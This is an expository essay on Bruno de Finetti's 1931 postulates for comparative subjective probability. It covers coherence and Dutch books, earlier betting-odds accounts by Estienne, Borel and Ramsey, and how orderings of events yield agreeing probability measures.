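# De Finetti's 1931 axioms for subjective probability and how they lead to a single probability measure

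## Events, comparisons of probability and the measures that fit them

Subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a number. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent is describing her own expectation of rain, and a second person with the same information may put it at 50 per cent without making a logical error. But degrees of confidence are not numbers to begin with, so we need to explain where the numbers come from and why they should follow the rules of probability theory.

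The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) gave an answer that starts from comparisons alone. In a 1931 Italian essay, titled *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* in Roberto Torretti's Spanish translation, he laid down four postulates for judgments of the form "this event is at least as probable as that one" and derived numerical probabilities from them. Wakker writes in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures* (1981) that this seems to be the first clear and precise statement of axioms for such judgments. De Finetti also held that objective probability never exists, but a reader who thinks that dice or molecules have objective chances can still accept every step of the derivation.

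One reason to start with comparisons is that people find them easier than numerical probabilities. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, cite the philosopher Patrick Suppes for the point that a person can realistically judge directly which of two events is more probable, but cannot put a number on the difference. The difficulty is getting from comparisons to numbers, which requires a few terms.

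### States, events and probabilities

Alba, Berta and Carla run a race that exactly one of them will win. A state is a full description of one way the matter under consideration may turn out. Here there are three states: a (Alba wins), b (Berta wins) and c (Carla wins). An event is a set of states, and it occurs if the true state belongs to the set. For example, "Alba or Carla wins" is the event {a, c}. De Finetti defined an event as a proposition that one does not yet know to be true or false, but the difference does not matter here, since every proposition about the race corresponds to the set of states in which it is true.

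The union A∪B occurs when at least one of A and B occurs, and the intersection A∩B occurs when both do. Two events are incompatible when they have no state in common, as with {a} and {b}. The certain event contains every state, and the impossible event, written ∅, contains none. Three states give eight events, including the certain and impossible events, and n states give 2ⁿ.

De Finetti assumed throughout that events form an algebra, which is a collection that contains the complement ("not A") of each of its members and the union and intersection of any two. This assumption is only slightly restrictive, because anyone who starts with a less complete collection can add the missing combinations.

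A finitely additive probability P assigns to each event in the algebra a number from 0 to 1. It gives the certain event 1, and it satisfies

P(A∪B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are incompatible.

Applying the sum rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of incompatible events. Most modern textbooks also require it for infinite sequences of such events, but de Finetti did not. He remarked that the probability of an infinite union may be larger than the sum of the separate probabilities. For example, if a whole number is chosen with no number favoured over any other, each number has probability 0, yet some number is certain to be chosen. With finitely many states, the two versions of the rule are equivalent.

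### From choices to an ordering

A probability ordering is a person's ranking of events by "at least as probable as", written ≽. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she considers A strictly more probable than B, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she considers them equally probable, written A ∼ B. The ranking covers every pair of events and is transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

An observer can discover such a ranking without asking for numbers, for example by offering bets. A bet on an event pays a fixed prize if the event occurs and a fixed worse result if it does not. Suppose a person can have either a bicycle if Alba wins and nothing otherwise, or the same bicycle if Berta wins and nothing otherwise. If she prefers the first bet, the observer records {a} ≻ {b}. The bets differ only in the event on which the prize depends, so her liking for bicycles cannot explain the choice. This assumes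 that the bicycle is worth as much to her whoever wins. De Finetti similarly compared the sacrifices a person would make to enjoy some advantage V if one event occurs with those she would make for the same V if another event occurs.

An agreeing measure for an ordering of events is a finitely additive probability P with P(A) ≥ P(B) exactly when A ≽ B. It therefore preserves both strict comparisons and ties. An almost agreeing measure need only satisfy P(A) ≥ P(B) whenever A ≽ B. It never reverses a comparison, but it may give two events equal probability when the person considers one more probable. Terms vary in the literature, and Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, also writes that a measure "represents" or "almost represents" an ordering.

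The difference between the two kinds of fit already arises under de Finetti's 1931 postulates, which rank every possible event above the impossible one. If the measure gives some possible event probability 0, that event gets the same number as the impossible event despite ranking higher, so the measure only almost agrees with the ordering.

Wakker gives a more striking example, in which a point lands somewhere on the line from 0 to 1 and the events are unions of finitely many intervals. The ordering ranks events by total length and breaks ties in favor of the event with more of its length in the left half of the line. The left half therefore ranks strictly above the right half, although each has length 1/2. Length is the only measure that almost agrees with this ordering, so no measure agrees with it.

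### The additivity postulate

De Finetti's first three postulates are nearly banal by his own account, and the fourth carries the weight. In words: if an event C is incompatible with A and with B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C". In symbols, for A∩C = ∅ and B∩C = ∅,

A ≽ B if and only if A∪C ≽ B∪C.

Under the additivity postulate, someone who thinks Alba is at least as likely to win as Berta must also think "Alba or Carla" is at least as probable as "Berta or Carla". A betting ticket on each pair shows why this is plausible. If Carla wins, both tickets pay, so neither is better. If Carla loses, one ticket pays if Alba wins and the other if Berta wins, so choosing between them requires only the comparison the person has already made.

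The restriction on C is necessary because, without it, C could be Alba's own victory. Someone who thinks Alba is more likely to win than Berta would then have to judge "Alba wins" more probable than "Alba or Berta wins", which is absurd.

Ibeling and colleagues discuss an equivalent form that removes the common part of two events instead of adding one: A ≽ B exactly when "A but not B" is at least as probable as "B but not A". Comparing "Alba or Carla" with "Berta or Carla" then reduces to comparing "Alba" with "Berta".

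No ordering that breaks the postulate can have an agreeing measure. If P agrees with the ordering and C is incompatible with both A and B, then

P(A∪C) − P(B∪C) = [P(A) + P(C)] − [P(B) + P(C)] = P(A) − P(B).

P(C) cancels, so the two differences have the same sign and the two comparisons must agree. The postulate therefore follows from the additivity of probability, though it refers only to how events are ranked.

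Decision theorists describe it as an independence axiom on events, because the ranking of A against B stays the same whichever common event one joins to both. *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) interprets the same condition in terms of voting, where a voter's preference about the outcomes of some proposals does not depend on the outcomes of the rest.

Because of its name, the additivity postulate can be confused with stochastic independence, which is a different property. Two events A and B are stochastically independent under a measure P when P(A∩B) = P(A)P(B). This condition concerns the probabilities of one pair of events and involves multiplication, whereas the additivity postulate constrains the entire ordering, contains no numbers and corresponds to addition. The postulate's condition that C be incompatible with A does not make A and C stochastically independent. If both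 have positive probability, they cannot be independent, because P(A∩C) is 0 and P(A)P(C) is not.

### Existence and uniqueness

The question of existence is whether an ordering that satisfies the additivity postulate has a measure that agrees with it. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) traces this question back to de Finetti. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that with fewer than five states, every ordering that satisfies de Finetti's postulates has an agreeing measure, but with five or more, some orderings have none.

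Even if some probability measure agrees with a set of comparisons, it may not be the only one. A race with three runners is enough to show this, since two different measures can agree with the same comparisons between its events.

| Winner | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Berta | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Alba | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Berta or Carla | 0.60 | 0.55 |
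| Alba or Carla | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Alba or Berta | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| any of the three | 1 | 1 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so both measures agree with the ordering of the eight events. Since an agreeing measure exists, the ordering satisfies the additivity postulate. But the ordering gives no reason to prefer 0.40 to 0.45 as the probability that Alba wins.

Other measures also agree with the ordering. Write p, q and r for the probabilities of Alba, Berta and Carla. A measure agrees with the ordering exactly when p > q > r and q + r > p. Because the three numbers sum to 1, the condition q + r > p means that p is below 1/2. Alba's probability may therefore lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2, Berta's between 1/4 and 1/2, and Carla's between 0 and 1/3. The agreeing measures fill the inside of a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The points on its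 edges only almost agree. At the first corner, for example, the three runners have equal probability although the person ranks them strictly.

For any finite number of states above one, if an ordering has no ties and at least one measure agrees with it, then infinitely many do. Every comparison is a strict inequality between sums of the states' probabilities, so a small enough change in those probabilities leaves every comparison intact. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe the agreeing measures as the interior of a polytope, a many-dimensional counterpart of the triangle.

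Ties can determine the probabilities. Suppose the person instead judges Alba exactly as probable as "Berta or Carla", and Berta exactly as probable as Carla. Then p = q + r and q = r, and the only solution is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Regoli reports a general test by Peter Fishburn for n states that all have positive probability. The agreeing measure is unique exactly when the ordering contains n − 1 ties between incompatible events and none of the resulting equations follows from the others. With three runners, uniqueness requires two such ties, and the ordering in the table has none.

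The two measures always lead to the same choice between bets with the same prize, but they can lead to different choices when the prizes differ. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and must choose between 100 euros if Alba wins and 120 euros if Berta wins. Under the first measure, the bets are worth 40 and 42 euros on average, so she should back Berta, but under the second they are worth 45 and 36, so she should back Alba.

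An ordering of events can also leave stochastic independence undetermined. Ibeling and colleagues construct an example with two events, such as a dry Saturday and a dry Sunday. One measure gives 25/36 to both days being dry, 5/36 to only Saturday being dry, 5/36 to only Sunday being dry and 1/36 to neither. Each day is then dry with probability 30/36, and the product of these probabilities is 25/36, so the events are stochastically independent. A second measure gives 27/36, 4/36, 4/36 and 1/36. Each day is now dry with probability 31/36, and the product is about 0.742, but both days are dry with probability 0.75, so the events are not independent. The two measures nevertheless order all sixteen events identically. A person's comparisons may therefore leave undecided whether she treats a dry Saturday as evidence about Sunday. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*,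 counts this as a reason for wanting more than an ordering, because theories of evidence and learning rely heavily on stochastic independence. De Finetti deliberately left stochastic independence and conditional probability for separate treatment.

An ordering of events by probability determines their numerical probabilities when it also covers enough other events to serve as a measuring scale. Lotteries with any number of tickets can provide these events, if the person considers the tickets in each lottery equally probable. De Finetti uses such equiprobable partitions to derive a single measure, and later authors looked for weaker richness conditions that would also guarantee one.

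## Measuring belief by betting odds, from 1903 to 1931

Before de Finetti derived probabilities from comparisons, several authors had measured a person's confidence by the terms on which she would bet. He did the same in the first half of his 1931 essay *Sul significato soggettivo della probabilità*, published in a Polish mathematical journal.

According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), textbooks of the time still used an early eighteenth-century definition of probability that did not involve bets. Under this definition, the probability of an event is the number of equally likely cases in its favour divided by the total number of equally likely cases. The sum rule then follows by counting. But often there are no equally likely cases to count. De Finetti gives the example of a police inspector with three suspects who wants to know how confident he can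 be that one of them is guilty. The inspector adds up his confidence in the three hypotheses, much as the sum rule prescribes, and de Finetti asked whether logic requires this.

### Estienne, Borel and Bernstein

In *The Beginnings of Axiomatic Subjective Probability*, Gallo and Diniz (2018) found two writers who defined subjective probability by betting odds before Ramsey and de Finetti. The earlier was Jean-Baptiste Estienne, a French artillery officer. In four articles from 1903 and 1904, he set out a "calcul des cotes", or calculus of odds, and applied it to army purchasing.

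Bayart (2003), in *Théorie des probabilités et pratiques industrielles*, describes a problem in which a manufacturer delivers 20,000 shell fuses and the army fires thirty of them before accepting or rejecting the lot. Estienne called a lot good if fewer than 1 per cent of its fuses would fail. By his calculation, an inspector who starts out 50 per cent confident that the lot is good should be 63 per cent confident if all thirty fuses work, and 26 per cent if one fails. To become 90 per cent confident, he would have to fire 159 fuses without a failure. An inspector who trusted the manufacturer enough to start out 90 per cent confident would not have to fire any. Estienne wrote in a 1925 letter that his dominant idea was that a test only modifies a prior conviction.

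The second of these authors, the mathematician Émile Borel, argued in a 1924 review of John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* that bets put a number on a probability just as trade puts a price on goods. To learn what a ton of coal is worth to its owner, one offers him more and more until he sells. Borel regarded probability as measurable and Keynes did not, according to Sakai (2021) in *Émile Borel Versus John Maynard Keynes*. A book review was an unusual place to define probability, and Bru, Bru and Chung (2009) remark in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* that Borel habitually concealed his most interesting ideas in publications where no one would look for them.

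The Russian mathematician Sergei Bernstein had meanwhile started from comparisons instead of bets. The main rule for combining events in his 1917 axioms concerns equal probability. Suppose A is as probable as A′, and B is as probable as B′. If A and B are incompatible, and so are A′ and B′, then A∪B is as probable as A′∪B′. Given n equally probable, incompatible events, one of which must occur, any union of m of them is therefore as probable as any other union of m, and Bernstein could assign each the number m/n. De Finetti's fourth postulate implies this rule and also covers events of unequal probability. Bernstein took the comparisons as given, whereas de Finetti would try to justify his postulates by what a person is willing to give up for a prize.

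### Ramsey's construction

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote his essay *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, the year after he died. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, concludes that Ramsey and de Finetti worked independently. De Finetti said he had a complete exposition of his theory by April 1928. He began publishing it in 1930 and seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

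Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring it by the strength of the accompanying feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted. He considered betting a fundamentally sound way to measure belief, but he objected to betting with money. Someone with savings of 500 pounds may refuse to stake them all on tomorrow's weather, even at odds she thinks are good. If the stakes are tiny, she may not bother to think about the bet at all. Ramsey therefore wanted a scale for the value of prizes, now called utility, and he needed to construct it without assuming he already knew the person's probabilities.

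He began with an event that the person believes to degree one half and that does not matter to her in itself, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose she would rather have a bicycle than a radio. She can choose to get the bicycle on heads and the radio on tails, or the reverse. If she thought heads more probable, she would want the bicycle on heads. If she is indifferent between the two options, she believes in heads and tails equally.

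The coin can then measure utilities. Let the bicycle have a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the radio for certain and a toss for the bicycle or nothing, the radio has utility 1/2. If she is indifferent between a lamp for certain and a toss for the radio or nothing, the lamp has utility 1/4. Further tosses make the scale as fine as desired if there is always a prize of the intermediate value, which Ramsey assumed. This assumption is a richness condition like de Finetti's, but it concerns prizes rather than events.

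Once the prizes have utilities, they can measure her belief in any other event. If she is indifferent between the lamp for certain and a bet that pays the bicycle if Alba wins and nothing otherwise, her probability for Alba's victory is 1/4. More generally, suppose she is indifferent between x for certain and an option that gives y if E occurs and z if it does not. Writing u for utility, and assuming that y and z differ in utility, we have

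P(E) = [u(x) − u(z)] / [u(y) − u(z)].

Ramsey proved that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. He added that a person who broke those laws could be led to accept bets on which she would lose whatever happened. Leonard Savage later also derived both probabilities and utilities from choices, but he obtained the probabilities first.

Gillies doubts that anyone can carry out Ramsey's procedure, because he sees no satisfactory way to compare the utility of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. He prefers money bets of moderate size. His objection overlooks that people do choose between swimming and reading, and Ramsey's scale depends on such choices, not on a comparison of the two pleasures. Ramsey's assumption that suitable prizes exist at every intermediate value is harder to defend.

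### The betting bank

According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), de Finetti never attended a course in probability or statistics, and the leading Italian authors of the time connected probability with frequencies. He worked at the central statistical institute in Rome until 1931, when he became an actuary in Trieste.

De Finetti's first definition of probability in the 1931 essay uses money. In it, a person has to run a bank that takes bets on a contest. For each event E, she sets the price p of a ticket that pays one lira if E occurs and nothing otherwise. She must then sell or buy as many tickets at that price as the public wants. De Finetti calls p the probability of E according to that person.

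An opponent who buys tickets worth S lire in total pays pS, and receives S if E occurs. His gain is (1 − p)S if E occurs and −pS if it does not. A negative S means that he sells tickets to the bank and so bets against E. Betting odds are another way to state the price p. A person who gives odds of 3 to 2 on E stakes 3 lire to win 2. This is the same as paying 3 lire for a ticket worth 5, so her price is 3/5, or 0.60. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a price of 0.20.

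Because the banker must be ready to trade in either direction, he has a reason to name the price he thinks is fair. Gillies compares him with a share dealer who has to name a price before learning whether the customer wants to buy or sell. If the dealer knew that the customer was selling, he would name a price below what he thought the shares were worth, and if the customer was buying, he would name one above it. De Finetti later had his students set such prices for Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who knew the most about football and nearly always did best.

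### Coherence and the sure loss

De Finetti calls a person coherent if no opponent can choose bets at her prices that guarantee him a gain. In his example, the competitors in a contest include two Italians, A and B. A banker prices a victory for A at 0.60 and a victory for B at 0.20. An opponent who buys a 100-lire ticket on each pays 80 lire in total and receives 100 if an Italian wins. The banker has therefore implicitly committed herself to a price of 0.80 for an Italian victory.

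Suppose she does not notice and names 0.75. The opponent can then buy a ticket on an Italian victory from her and sell her one on each competitor, where each winning ticket pays 100 lire.

| Opponent's trade | At the start | If A wins | If B wins | If neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys the ticket on Italy | −75 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| sells the ticket on A | +60 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| sells the ticket on B | +20 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
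| total | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He makes a net 5 lire, whoever wins. If she had priced an Italian victory at 0.85, he could have made the same 5 lire by reversing every trade. Later authors call such a combination of bets a Dutch book.

Any three prices from 0 to 1 are coherent in this example, as long as the price for Italy is the sum of the prices for A and B. The banker can therefore hold many different opinions about A and B and still be coherent. De Finetti considers all such opinions equally legitimate from the standpoint of logic.

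He checks single events in the same way. If a person gives one event two prices, an opponent can buy from her at the lower price and sell to her at the higher. If her price is negative, she pays people to take her tickets, and if it is above 1, she buys tickets for more than they can pay out. A certain event must have price 1 and an impossible event price 0.

Coherence also allows a possible event to have price 0. The opponent then gets a ticket for free, but he gains nothing if the event does not occur, and de Finetti's definition rules out only prices that let the opponent gain in every case. In this respect coherence is weaker than his comparative postulates, which rank every possible event above the impossible one.

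### Why the prices must sum to 1

For the general proof, de Finetti takes incompatible events E₁, …, Eₙ, all possible, of which one must occur. Let their prices be p₁, …, pₙ, and let the opponent stake S₁, …, Sₙ on them. His tickets cost him p₁S₁ + … + pₙSₙ in total. If Eₕ occurs, only the ticket on Eₕ pays, and his gain is

Gₕ = Sₕ − (p₁S₁ + … + pₙSₙ).

There is one such equation for each event, so the opponent has n equations for his n stakes. Whether he can obtain any gains he likes depends on the determinant of the system, a number computed from its coefficients. If the determinant is not zero, the equations have a solution for every choice of G₁, …, Gₙ. With two events it is

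(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁p₂ = 1 − p₁ − p₂,

and with n events it is 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Unless the prices sum to 1, then, the opponent can choose stakes that make all of his gains positive.

De Finetti points out that equal stakes are enough. If every stake is S, every gain is (1 − p₁ − … − pₙ)S. Suppose the prices for Alba, Berta and Carla are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, which sum to 0.95. The opponent buys a 100-lire ticket on each runner for 95 lire altogether, and one is certain to pay 100. If the prices summed to more than 1, he would sell the three tickets instead.

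The sum rule follows. In the contest with the two Italians, the prices for A, B and "neither" must sum to 1, and so must the prices for "an Italian wins" and "neither". Subtracting the price for "neither" from both totals leaves the price for "an Italian wins" equal to the sum of the prices for A and B.

It remains to show that a person whose prices are not negative and sum to 1 is safe from a sure loss. Multiply each possible gain by the price of the corresponding event and add the results:

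p₁G₁ + … + pₙGₙ = (p₁S₁ + … + pₙSₙ)(1 − p₁ − … − pₙ) = 0.

If all the gains were positive, the left-hand side would be positive, because no price is negative and at least one is above 0. So the opponent cannot gain in every case, whatever stakes he chooses.

De Finetti extends this result to overlapping events. Any finite list of events divides the possibilities into finitely many incompatible cases, according to which events on the list occur. A bet on an event is equivalent to bets with the same stake on each of the cases in which it occurs. Every system of bets thus reduces to bets on incompatible cases, to which the previous proof applies. A person's prices for an algebra of events are therefore coherent exactly when they form a finitely additive probability.

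### Love and fear of risk

De Finetti expected readers to distrust this definition. The price someone names for a bet may depend on how much she enjoys or fears risk, as well as how confident she is. A cautious person who thinks Alba is as likely to win as to lose might pay only 40 lire for a ticket that pays 100 lire if Alba wins.

De Finetti accepted that fear of risk could affect the price of a single bet, but not the prices set by a bank. A cautious person acting as the bank must also sell tickets at 40 lire, and fear of risk gives her no reason to sell them cheaply. If she also prices a ticket on Alba's defeat at 40, an opponent can buy both tickets for 80 lire and collect 100. De Finetti generalized this to n incompatible cases that she judges equally probable and of which one must occur. Their prices must be equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/n, and an event made up of m of the cases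 has price m/n. He concluded that neither love nor fear of risk can move a coherent person from that price.

This conclusion depends partly on the rules of the bank. Gillies notes that real share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. A cautious person allowed to do the same might buy tickets on Alba at 40 lire and sell them at 60, and nobody could exploit her. The bank's rules forbid her to act on this caution. The size of the stakes is another difficulty. Gillies requires them to be small relative to the person's wealth, whereas de Finetti's banker must accept bets of any size, including some that could ruin her.

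De Finetti also assumes that equally probable events have equal prices, which may be false if money is worth more to the person when one of them occurs. For example, a homeowner without insurance might think a flood as likely as no flood, but price a ticket on the flood at 0.70, because she would need the money then, and a ticket on no flood at 0.30. Her prices are coherent because they sum to 1, but they do not measure her beliefs, which give each event a probability of 0.50.

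De Finetti thought the bank fully answered the worry about risk for a coherent person. But he granted that such a simple device might look artificial and leave some doubt, so he turned to comparisons of events. He still kept the bank for measurement, and compared it to a thermometer. One can define "hotter" by observing which of two bodies gives heat to the other, but measuring a body's temperature this way requires many other bodies for comparison, while a thermometer gives the number directly.

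Such comparisons avoid the trouble with stakes, because both bets offer the same prize, so a person's attitude to risk need not affect which one she prefers. But the homeowner would still prefer the bet that pays out if there is a flood, even though she considers the two events equally probable.

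## De Finetti's four postulates and his argument for them from preferences

Coherence required a person running the betting bank to price an event made up of m out of n equally probable cases at m/n. This reason doesn't apply without the bank, so de Finetti began the comparative half of his 1931 essay by asking what justifies measuring probability by the ratio of favourable to possible cases.

### Favourable and possible cases

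De Finetti argued that the choice of the ratio as a measure of probability is not purely conventional, unlike the choice of the metre as a measure of length. A person who calls one event "more probable" than another already means that she has more confidence in it, so a numerical scale must give that event the larger number. Anyone who adopts the ratio must therefore prove that it does so.

Suppose one urn holds five balls, two of them white, and another holds seven, three of them white. A person thinks that within each urn, every ball is equally likely to be drawn. Since 3/7 is larger than 2/5, the usual definition of probability makes white more probable from the second urn. But she has only compared balls in the same urn, and it is not obvious that she must logically be more confident of drawing white from the second urn than from the first.

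In general, let E₁ have m₁ favourable cases out of n₁ and let E₂ have m₂ out of n₂, with the cases equally probable within each group. The ratio of favourable cases to all cases is a legitimate measure only if a person must rank E₁ at least as high as E₂ exactly when m₁n₂ ≥ m₂n₁. De Finetti did not find this condition very interesting in itself, because the definition it supports is banal. But he thought it amounts to a condition on how events combine, and he called that condition the only true logical basis of the calculus of probability. He looked for it in two ways, first by changing the numerical scale and then by doing without numbers.

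### Probability on other scales

Squaring probabilities does not change how they rank events. On the squared scale, heads and tails of a fair coin each have the value 0.25, and "heads or tails" still has the value 1. The sum rule fails on this scale because 0.25 + 0.25 is not 1, although the person's opinions about the coin have not changed. The usual form of the rule therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. De Finetti considered the ordinary scale only the most convenient of infinitely many legitimate ones.

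He examined every scale of the form Q = φ(P), where P is ordinary probability and φ is an increasing function, which he also took to be continuous. Write ω for φ(0), the value of the impossible event, and τ for φ(1), the value of the certain event. Let A and B be incompatible, with Q(A) = x and Q(B) = y. Their ordinary probabilities are φ⁻¹(x) and φ⁻¹(y), which can be added, and converting the sum back to the new scale gives

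Q(A∪B) = S(x, y) = φ(φ⁻¹(x) + φ⁻¹(y)).

On the scale of squares, S(x, y) = (√x + √y)², and for the coin this gives (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, as it should. The formula for S differs from scale to scale, but on every scale the value of A∪B is a function of the values of A and B alone, whatever the events are about.

De Finetti listed six properties of S, each of which corresponds to a property of ordinary addition.

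| Property of S | In symbols | For ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric | S(x, y) = S(y, x) | x + y = y + x |
| ω acts as zero | S(ω, x) = x | 0 + x = x |
| increasing | S(x, y) > S(x, z) if y > z | x + y > x + z if y > z |
| continuous | small changes in x and y change S(x, y) only slightly | the same |
| associative | S(S(x, y), z) = S(x, S(y, z)) | (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) |
| Archimedean | however little x exceeds ω, combining it with itself often enough gives a value above τ | nx > 1 for large enough n, if x > 0 |

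These properties exclude some rules that might seem reasonable. Suppose a person rates "Alba or Berta wins" as highly as the likelier of the two victories, so that S(x, y) is the larger of x and y. This rule is symmetric, associative and continuous, with ω as its zero. But if Alba is the likelier winner, including Berta does not raise the rating, so S is not increasing and no change of scale can turn it into addition.

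De Finetti also proved the converse. Given a law S with the six properties and a value τ for the certain event, there is exactly one function φ that relates S to ordinary addition. The construction of φ starts with n incompatible events that all have the value x. Combining their values one after another with S gives a result that grows continuously with x, so it equals τ for exactly one x, which is the value of an event with probability 1/n. Combining m such values gives the value for probability m/n, and continuity gives the values for irrational probabilities.

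His example is the law S(x, y) = x + y + axy, where a is a constant. An earlier author, Medolaghi, had studied it as a possible correction to the sum rule. Under this law,

1 + aS(x, y) = (1 + ax)(1 + ay),

so the logarithms of 1 + ax and 1 + ay add up in the ordinary way. An event with ordinary probability p has the value φ(p) = (e^(αp) − 1)/a, where α = log(1 + aτ). If a and τ are both 1, this simplifies to 2^p − 1. An event with probability 1/2 then has the value 0.414, and two such events, if they are incompatible, combine to 0.414 + 0.414 + 0.172 = 1. Medolaghi's formula therefore corrects nothing. It attaches different numbers to the same degrees of probability, and every theorem keeps its meaning.

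De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, used the same idea to address readers who believe in objective probability. Such a reader would presumably pay a higher price for a bet on a more probable event, so his prices are a function of his probabilities. Since coherent prices obey the sum rule, De Finetti concluded that the probabilities must obey it too. The argument shows only that they obey it after a suitable change of scale, but by his own 1931 analysis, that is the only version of the rule worth defending.

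The six properties have different sources. S is symmetric and associative because joining events in any order gives the same union. The additivity postulate, in numerical form, is that S exists and is increasing. Continuity depends on a richness condition. De Finetti pointed out that φ must be continuous if every number between ω and τ is to be available as the probability of some event. A race with three runners doesn't meet this condition, because it has only eight events and therefore at most eight probability values.

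De Finetti compared this procedure to showing that a geometrical result holds in every coordinate system. Geometers can also work from axioms, without coordinates, and he thought that method more conclusive.

### The four postulates

The axioms concern only the relation "at least as probable as".

1. For any two events A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
2. Every event that is possible but not certain ranks strictly below the certain event and strictly above the impossible event.
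3. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
4. If C is incompatible with A and with B, then A ≽ B if and only if A∪C ≽ B∪C.

De Finetti thought that completeness, the first postulate, committed a person to practically nothing, because one can restrict the theory to events that she is able to compare. That restriction is harder to make than it sounds, because his events form an algebra. Someone who can rank Alba, Berta and Carla must also be able to compare Alba with "Berta or Carla", since she cannot drop that union while keeping Berta and Carla as events.

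Half of the second postulate follows from the rest. Suppose every possible event ranks strictly above the impossible event, and let A be an event that is not certain. Then "not A" is possible, so it ranks strictly above the impossible event. Joining A to both sides shows that the certain event ranks strictly above A. Suppes's modern version of the postulates, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, accordingly requires a strict comparison only with the impossible event.

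### Adding two comparisons

The additivity postulate joins the same event to both sides of a comparison. De Finetti derived a more general rule from it, labelled (4′), for joining different events to the two sides. The rule applies when A is incompatible with C, and B is incompatible with D. If A ≽ B and C ≽ D, then A∪C ≽ B∪D. Conversely, if A∪C ≽ B∪D, then at least one of A ≽ B and C ≽ D holds.

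He illustrated the rule with the Italian football championship. Before the season, someone thinks Roma more likely to win the title than Ambrosiana, the name under which Inter Milan then played, and Lazio more likely to win it than Milan. She must then think that a team from Rome is more likely to win than a team from Milan. Joining Lazio to both sides of the first comparison gives

Roma or Lazio ≻ Ambrosiana or Lazio,

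and joining Ambrosiana to both sides of the second gives

Ambrosiana or Lazio ≻ Ambrosiana or Milan.

The conclusion follows by transitivity. She needs no opinion on whether Roma is more likely to win than Lazio, or on how likely any of the four teams is to win. But if she ranked Roma above Ambrosiana and Milan above Lazio, these two comparisons would not determine which city is more likely to have the champion. That would depend on the sizes of the differences in probability between the teams, which an ordering does not give.

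The proof is this short because at most one of the four teams can win. In general, A may overlap with B or D, and so may C. De Finetti dealt with overlaps in a footnote by setting aside the part that A and B share and the part that C and D share. He wrongly took it as obvious that the four remainders are incompatible with one another. For example, let A and D both be Alba's victory in the race, B Carla's and C Berta's. Then A and B share nothing, and neither do C and D, so nothing is set aside, but A and D are the same event.

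The rule itself is correct, and applying the additivity postulate three times proves it. The notation C∖B means the part of C outside B.

- From A ≽ B, joining C∖B to both sides gives A∪(C∖B) ≽ B∪C.
- From C ≽ D, joining B∖C to both sides gives B∪C ≽ D∪(B∖C).
- By transitivity, A∪(C∖B) ≽ D∪(B∖C), and joining B∩C to both sides gives A∪C ≽ B∪D.

At each step, the newly joined event is incompatible with the events on both sides. If either of the two original comparisons is strict, so is the conclusion. The converse follows, because if neither A ≽ B nor C ≽ D held, then B ≻ A and D ≻ C, which would give B∪D ≻ A∪C.

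The rule expresses law S without numbers. Suppose A and C are incompatible, and so are B and D. If A ∼ B and C ∼ D, then A∪C ∼ B∪D, so the rank of a union of incompatible events depends only on the ranks of those events. If one of them becomes more probable and the other no less probable, the union also becomes more probable. De Finetti regarded this as the essential content of the sum rule.

### Sacrifices for a prize

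To explain why anyone should accept the postulates, de Finetti starts from the idea that people will sacrifice more to receive an advantage V if an event occurs when they think the event more probable. The sacrifices may be of any kind. Ranking A as at least as probable as B means being willing to make every sacrifice to receive V if A occurs that one would make to receive V if B occurs.

On this account transitivity is hard to deny. If a person would do for V-if-A everything she would do for V-if-B, and for V-if-B everything she would do for V-if-C, then she would do for V-if-A everything she would do for V-if-C. Completeness is easier to doubt. She might give up a free Saturday but not 50 euros to get a bicycle if Alba wins, and 50 euros but not the Saturday to get it if Berta wins. Neither list of acceptable sacrifices then contains the other, so the two events are not comparable. De Finetti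 excluded such cases by assuming that she can always tell whether she would sacrifice more, less or the same.

De Finetti defended the second postulate by observing that nobody would give up more for V on an uncertain condition than for V unconditionally, or less than nothing. This places every event between the impossible and the certain one, but the postulate requires the comparisons to be strict. They are strict only if a person would give up something for V conditional on any possible event, however improbable. A coherent banker need not do so, since she may price a possible event at 0.

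De Finetti then turned to additivity. He showed that if B and C are both incompatible with A, and C ≽ B, then A∪C ≽ A∪B.

1. To enjoy V if A occurs, the person is willing to bear s.
2. To enjoy V also if B occurs, she is willing to bear s′ in addition. She would therefore bear s and s′ together for V if A∪B occurs.
3. She considers C at least as probable as B. Having borne s to secure V if A occurs, she will therefore still be willing to bear s′ to enjoy V if C occurs as well.
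4. So she would bear s and s′ together for V if A∪C occurs, and A∪C ranks at least as high as A∪B.

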